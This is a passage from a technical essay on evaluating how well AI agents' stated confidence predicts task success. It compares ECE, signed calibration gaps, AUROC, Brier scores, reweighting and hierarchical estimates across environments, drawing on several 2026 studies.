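The first assumption is the same as label shift, so the formula applies to the running example. The predictor calibrated in A has a mean confidence of 0.856 on successes and 0.576 on failures, which gives an ECE of 0.576 − 0.72a, where a is the success rate. ECE is 0 at A's success rate of 80% and 0.432 at B's rate of 20%, rising by 0.072 for every ten-point fall in the success rate. The formula doesn't hold above 80%, where the predictor becomes underconfident and ECE rises again, reaching 0.144 if every run succeeds.

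To see how much this matters in practice, Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open models or model settings on five sets of questions. The pairs differed in size or in how much the model reasoned before answering. Across the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67. That alone doesn't show that the more accurate models' lower ECE was undeserved, because they might also be better at judging their own answers. They therefore made three further comparisons that control for accuracy:

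- Instance-aligned: use only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly.
- Distribution-aligned: reweight the stronger model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the weaker model's.
- Candidate-aligned: have both models judge the same pool of answers, made up of one answer from each.

The table shows ECE for stated confidence on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The larger model answered 71.7% correctly and the smaller one 41.4%.

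| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model's advantage disappears on questions with shared outcomes and reverses after reweighting, but remains when both models judge the same answers. Yang and colleagues made 720 comparisons using ECE or the Brier score and three ways of measuring confidence, and the ranking reversed in 265 of them. When they resampled the questions, 122 of those reversals persisted in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were much rarer when the models' accuracies differed by less than ten points. The models only answered questions, so these frequencies may not apply to agents.

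They recommend the distribution-aligned comparison as the default. If accuracy falls from a to a′, this comparison multiplies the weight of each right answer by a′/a and of each wrong answer by (1−a′)/(1−a), the label-shift weights from the correction formula. From A to B, the weights are 0.25 for right answers and 4 for wrong ones. Applying them to the runs in A gives an ECE of 0.432, which equals the predictor's ECE in B.

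The comparison therefore relies on the same assumption as prior correction. Yang and colleagues require that when accuracy changes, confidence on right answers stays comparable, and so does confidence on wrong answers. This condition fails in the version of B with misleading failures, where reweighting still gives an ECE of 0.432 but the predictor's actual ECE is 0.522.

Reweighting also favors the agent whose own success rate is the target, a bias unrelated to label shift. Suppose one agent has A's success rate (80%), another has B's (20%), and each has a perfectly calibrated predictor. Reweighting the first agent's runs to a 20% success rate raises its predictor's ECE to 0.432, while the other predictor's ECE stays at 0. Reweighting the second agent's runs to 80% instead reverses the result. Yang and colleagues use the weaker model's success rate as the target, so some of their reversals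 may show only that the stronger model's confidence suited its own accuracy. The instance-aligned comparison is fairer in this example. If the two agents' outcomes are independent, half of the shared outcomes are successes and both predictors have an ECE of 0.216.

Reweighting is a reasonable way to estimate how a predictor might behave at another success rate, but it can't replace grading runs at that rate. Reports that give a reweighted ECE should also include the raw ECE and both accuracies.

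### What to report for each environment

A useful report gives the following for every environment:

- The success rate, with the number of runs and of distinct tasks behind it. Without the success rate, nobody can interpret ECE or apply prior correction.
- The signed calibration gap, with a confidence interval. A positive gap means that the operator will tend to finish too many runs, and a negative one too few.
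- A reliability curve, which plots the observed success rate against stated confidence for each bin. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The curve also shows errors that cancel in the signed gap.
- AUROC, calculated only from pairs of runs in that environment.
- The Brier score next to the score of a constant forecast of that environment's base rate, b × (1 − b).

For the predictor calibrated in A and used in both environments, the main figures would be:

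| | A | B | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Success rate | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Signed gap | 0 | +43.2 points | +21.6 points |
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Brier score | 0.115 | 0.314 | 0.215 |
| Brier score of a constant | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Brier skill score | 0.28 | −0.96 | 0.14 |

In B, the predictor's Brier score is almost twice that of a constant forecast. Someone who read only the last column would miss this, because the pooled skill score is positive, meaning that the predictor beats a constant forecast on the pooled data. AUROC is the same in both environments, so the predictor needs to be recalibrated in B rather than replaced.

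*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) follows much of this practice. The study tested agents that could ask the user for missing details and stated their confidence at every step. For GPT-5.1, it shows a separate reliability curve for each combination of three prompting methods and five benchmarks. ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and all 15 curves were below the diagonal.

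The table shows results for three of the benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (a simulated online shop), and REAL (copies of 11 real websites). The results use the simplest prompting method and the confidence stated at the last step. In the two clarification versions, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks. Since the agent was overconfident throughout, the signed gap equals the ECE. The last column is calculated from the success rate.

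| Benchmark | Success rate | Signed gap | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld-Clarification | 36.2% | +53.7 points | 0.865 | 0.496 | 0.231 |
| REAL | 32.1% | +52.1 points | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.218 |
| WebShop-Clarification | 24.5% | +64.2 points | 0.628 | 0.588 | 0.185 |

The first two rows have nearly the same success rate, gap and Brier score, but need different remedies. On ALFWorld-Clarification, the agent's confidence ranks successful runs above failed ones well, so recalibration could make it a good predictor. On REAL, the ranking is no better than chance, so recalibration could do little more than replace each estimate with the base rate. The errors all have the same sign, so a pooled ECE of about 0.57 would summarize the overconfidence fairly, but it would hide the difference in ranking.

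The figures also show why a report should state how many runs it counts. Matsnev ran each method once on 100 tasks per benchmark, but 100 graded runs can't produce a success rate of 36.2%. The calculation must have left some runs out, and if the omitted runs tended to fail, the true success rate is lower.

Even within one environment, a high AUROC may have a simpler explanation, such as run length. On the standard version of ALFWorld, where failed runs tend to be longer, the agent's last stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.849, while scoring each run as 1 divided by its number of steps gave 0.957. A report on finished runs should include a simple baseline like this for comparison.

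### Scoring predictions made throughout a run

An operator who may stop a run at any step needs an accurate probability of success at every step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) argue in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that the usual measures don't test for this. The right probability at a step is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent continued many times from that point. Raghu et al. want a score that a predictor can maximize only by giving that probability at every step.

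A score with this property for a single prediction is called strictly proper. The Brier score is one example. If the true chance of success is q and the predictor outputs p, the expected score is

q × (1−p)² + (1−q) × p² = q × (1−q) + (p−q)²

which is lowest at p = q. Raghu and colleagues prove that ECE isn't strictly proper, since a constant forecast of the base rate also has an ECE of zero.

Averaging a run's predictions before scoring them can also reward exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at the first step and then moves to 70% or 30% at the second. A truthful predictor's average would be 60% or 40%. A predictor could get a better Brier score by exaggerating to 90% or 10% at the second step, because its average would then match the best final estimate of 70% or 30%.

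Raghu and colleagues instead score every step separately and add up the results with positive weights fixed in advance. They prove that only reporting the true probability at each step maximizes the expected total. They tested this on 201 τ²-bench runs by Gemma 4 31B, an open model. For each step, they used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Platt scaling changed AUROC by only 0.010 but raised the score by 5.67. The stated confidence scored 5.66 below a constant forecast of the base rate before scaling and 0.008 above that forecast afterwards.

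The comparison with the constant is more informative than the size of the improvement, because it shows that the recalibrated confidence contained almost no information beyond the base rate. The improvement depends heavily on a few extreme values, since the logarithmic score's penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. A wrong prediction of 95% receives a penalty of only 3.0, so an average shortfall of 5.66 must come largely from stated confidences at or very near 100%. The Brier score is never worse than 1, which makes it a safer choice for agents that often claim certainty.

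Raghu and colleagues' default weights add up to 1 within each run, so the first step of a short run counts for more than the first step of a long one. Successful runs are often short, so this weighting can reward overconfidence at the first step. If successes take 7 steps and failures 30, the first step has a weight of 0.25 in a success and 0.065 in a failure. With a true success rate of 20%, a predictor with no other information gets the best expected score by outputting 49% at the first step. Raghu and colleagues say that their theorem applies separately to each run length, but the length is unknown at the first step. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid this problem, as do separate Brier scores at, say, steps 1, 5 and 10 for all runs still in progress.

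Environments still need to be separated even when every step is scored. In the pool of A and B, a predictor that outputs only each environment's base rate appears to have skill at every step.

The same study shows how leaving out unfinished runs can distort a report. Of 500 WebShop runs, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 because the agent's output was malformed. Of the remaining 308 runs, 163 finished, in about 10 steps on average, and 145 reached the 30-step limit. Scoring only the finished runs would leave out nearly half of the 308, probably the harder ones.

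They treat the outcome of a run that reaches the step limit as unknown, since it might have succeeded with more steps. For an operator, the limit is part of the environment, so a run that reaches it has failed, as has a run with malformed output. Counting both as failures, at most 163 of the 500 runs (33%) succeeded. A report should use all 500 runs as the denominator.

### Objections to splitting the results

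Splitting makes each group smaller, and ECE is unreliable in small groups because random differences between stated and observed rates always increase it. These differences give the corrected predictor in B an ECE of about 0.05 with 100 runs and 0.09 with 25. An operator who split 400 runs evenly among 16 environments would find apparent miscalibration in nearly all of them.

The signed gap doesn't have this bias, because positive and negative errors average out over many samples. It is still noisy, with a standard error of 3.4 points for 100 runs and 6.8 for 25. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. With 15 runs from B, the 95% interval for the gap would be about ±17 points, which is narrow enough to detect the uncorrected predictor's 43-point error but too wide to detect a 10-point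 error.

Repeated runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger than if they were independent. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that intervals based on resampling individual runs greatly understate this uncertainty. It proposes resampling tasks first and then runs within each task, separately for each application.

Hierarchical models go further and let environments share information. They estimate how much the gap varies between environments and pull each noisy estimate toward the average:

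estimate = w × (gap in this environment) + (1−w) × (average gap), where w = v / (v + s²)

Here v is the variance of the true gaps between environments and s is the standard error of this environment's gap. Suppose gaps average +10 points and have a standard deviation of 10. An environment with an observed gap of +30 would get an estimate of about +24 if the gap came from 25 runs, and about +28 if it came from 100 runs.

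*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses hierarchical models to reduce the noise from tasks with few questions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on an agent benchmark and finds that hierarchical models give the most stable estimates as the amount of data changes. Both studies concern success rates, but the same arithmetic applies to calibration gaps.

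However, a hierarchical model pulls real outliers toward the average along with the noise. In Cao's audit, most agents' success predictions had almost no error, but GPT-5 mini's had a large error. With few runs, a hierarchical estimate would have made that error look smaller, so a report should also show the unadjusted error.

A simpler option is to group environments with similar success rates, as Hamill and Juras did with places that had similar rainfall. Under label shift this loses nothing, because those environments need the same correction. But ALFWorld-Clarification and REAL would be in the same group, and averaging would hide their very different AUROCs.

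Another objection is that if an operator calls a task hard because the agent failed at it, the grouping creates apparent miscalibration. Suppose every task has a 50% chance of success, the predictor always says 50%, and the agent attempts each task four times. The operator labels tasks with at most one success hard and those with at least three easy. Chance alone would produce an average success rate of 20% in the hard group and 80% in the easy one. The predictor would seem overconfident by 30 points on hard tasks and underconfident by 30 on easy ones, although it is perfectly calibrated and all the tasks are equally difficult.

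The operator can avoid this problem by choosing the groups before looking at the results. The groups can be based on the benchmark's own categories, the time a human needs for each task, or the success rates of other agents. If only this agent's results are available, the operator can group tasks by the results of the first two attempts and measure calibration on the other two. In the example, both groups would then have a success rate of 50% and the apparent errors would disappear.

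Even when the groups are fixed beforehand, a good predictor can look miscalibrated within them. If it can only partly tell easy tasks from hard ones, it will be underconfident on the easy tasks and overconfident on the hard ones, as in the hard-easy effect. Anyone who uses the predictor on only one of the groups will therefore get estimates that are, on average, too low or too high.

The last objection is that a deployed agent may not know which environment it is in. If requests from A and B arrive in equal numbers without labels, the predictor calibrated on the pool correctly outputs 0.857 for a good signal. Nobody could act on separate figures for A and B in that case, so the pooled figure is the relevant one. The report should therefore include it too, along with the share of runs from each environment.

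The separate figures are useful when that mix changes, because the signed gap for any mix is the average of the environments' gaps, weighted by their shares. If B's share rises from 50% to 80%, the gap becomes 0.2 × (−19.3) + 0.8 × 19.3 = +11.6 points, provided that runs within each environment stay the same. An operator can calculate this in advance from the separate gaps, but not from the pooled gap of zero. Brier scores average in the same way. ECE doesn't, because errors from different environments can cancel when pooled, and AUROC doesn't, because it also depends on pairs of runs from different environments.
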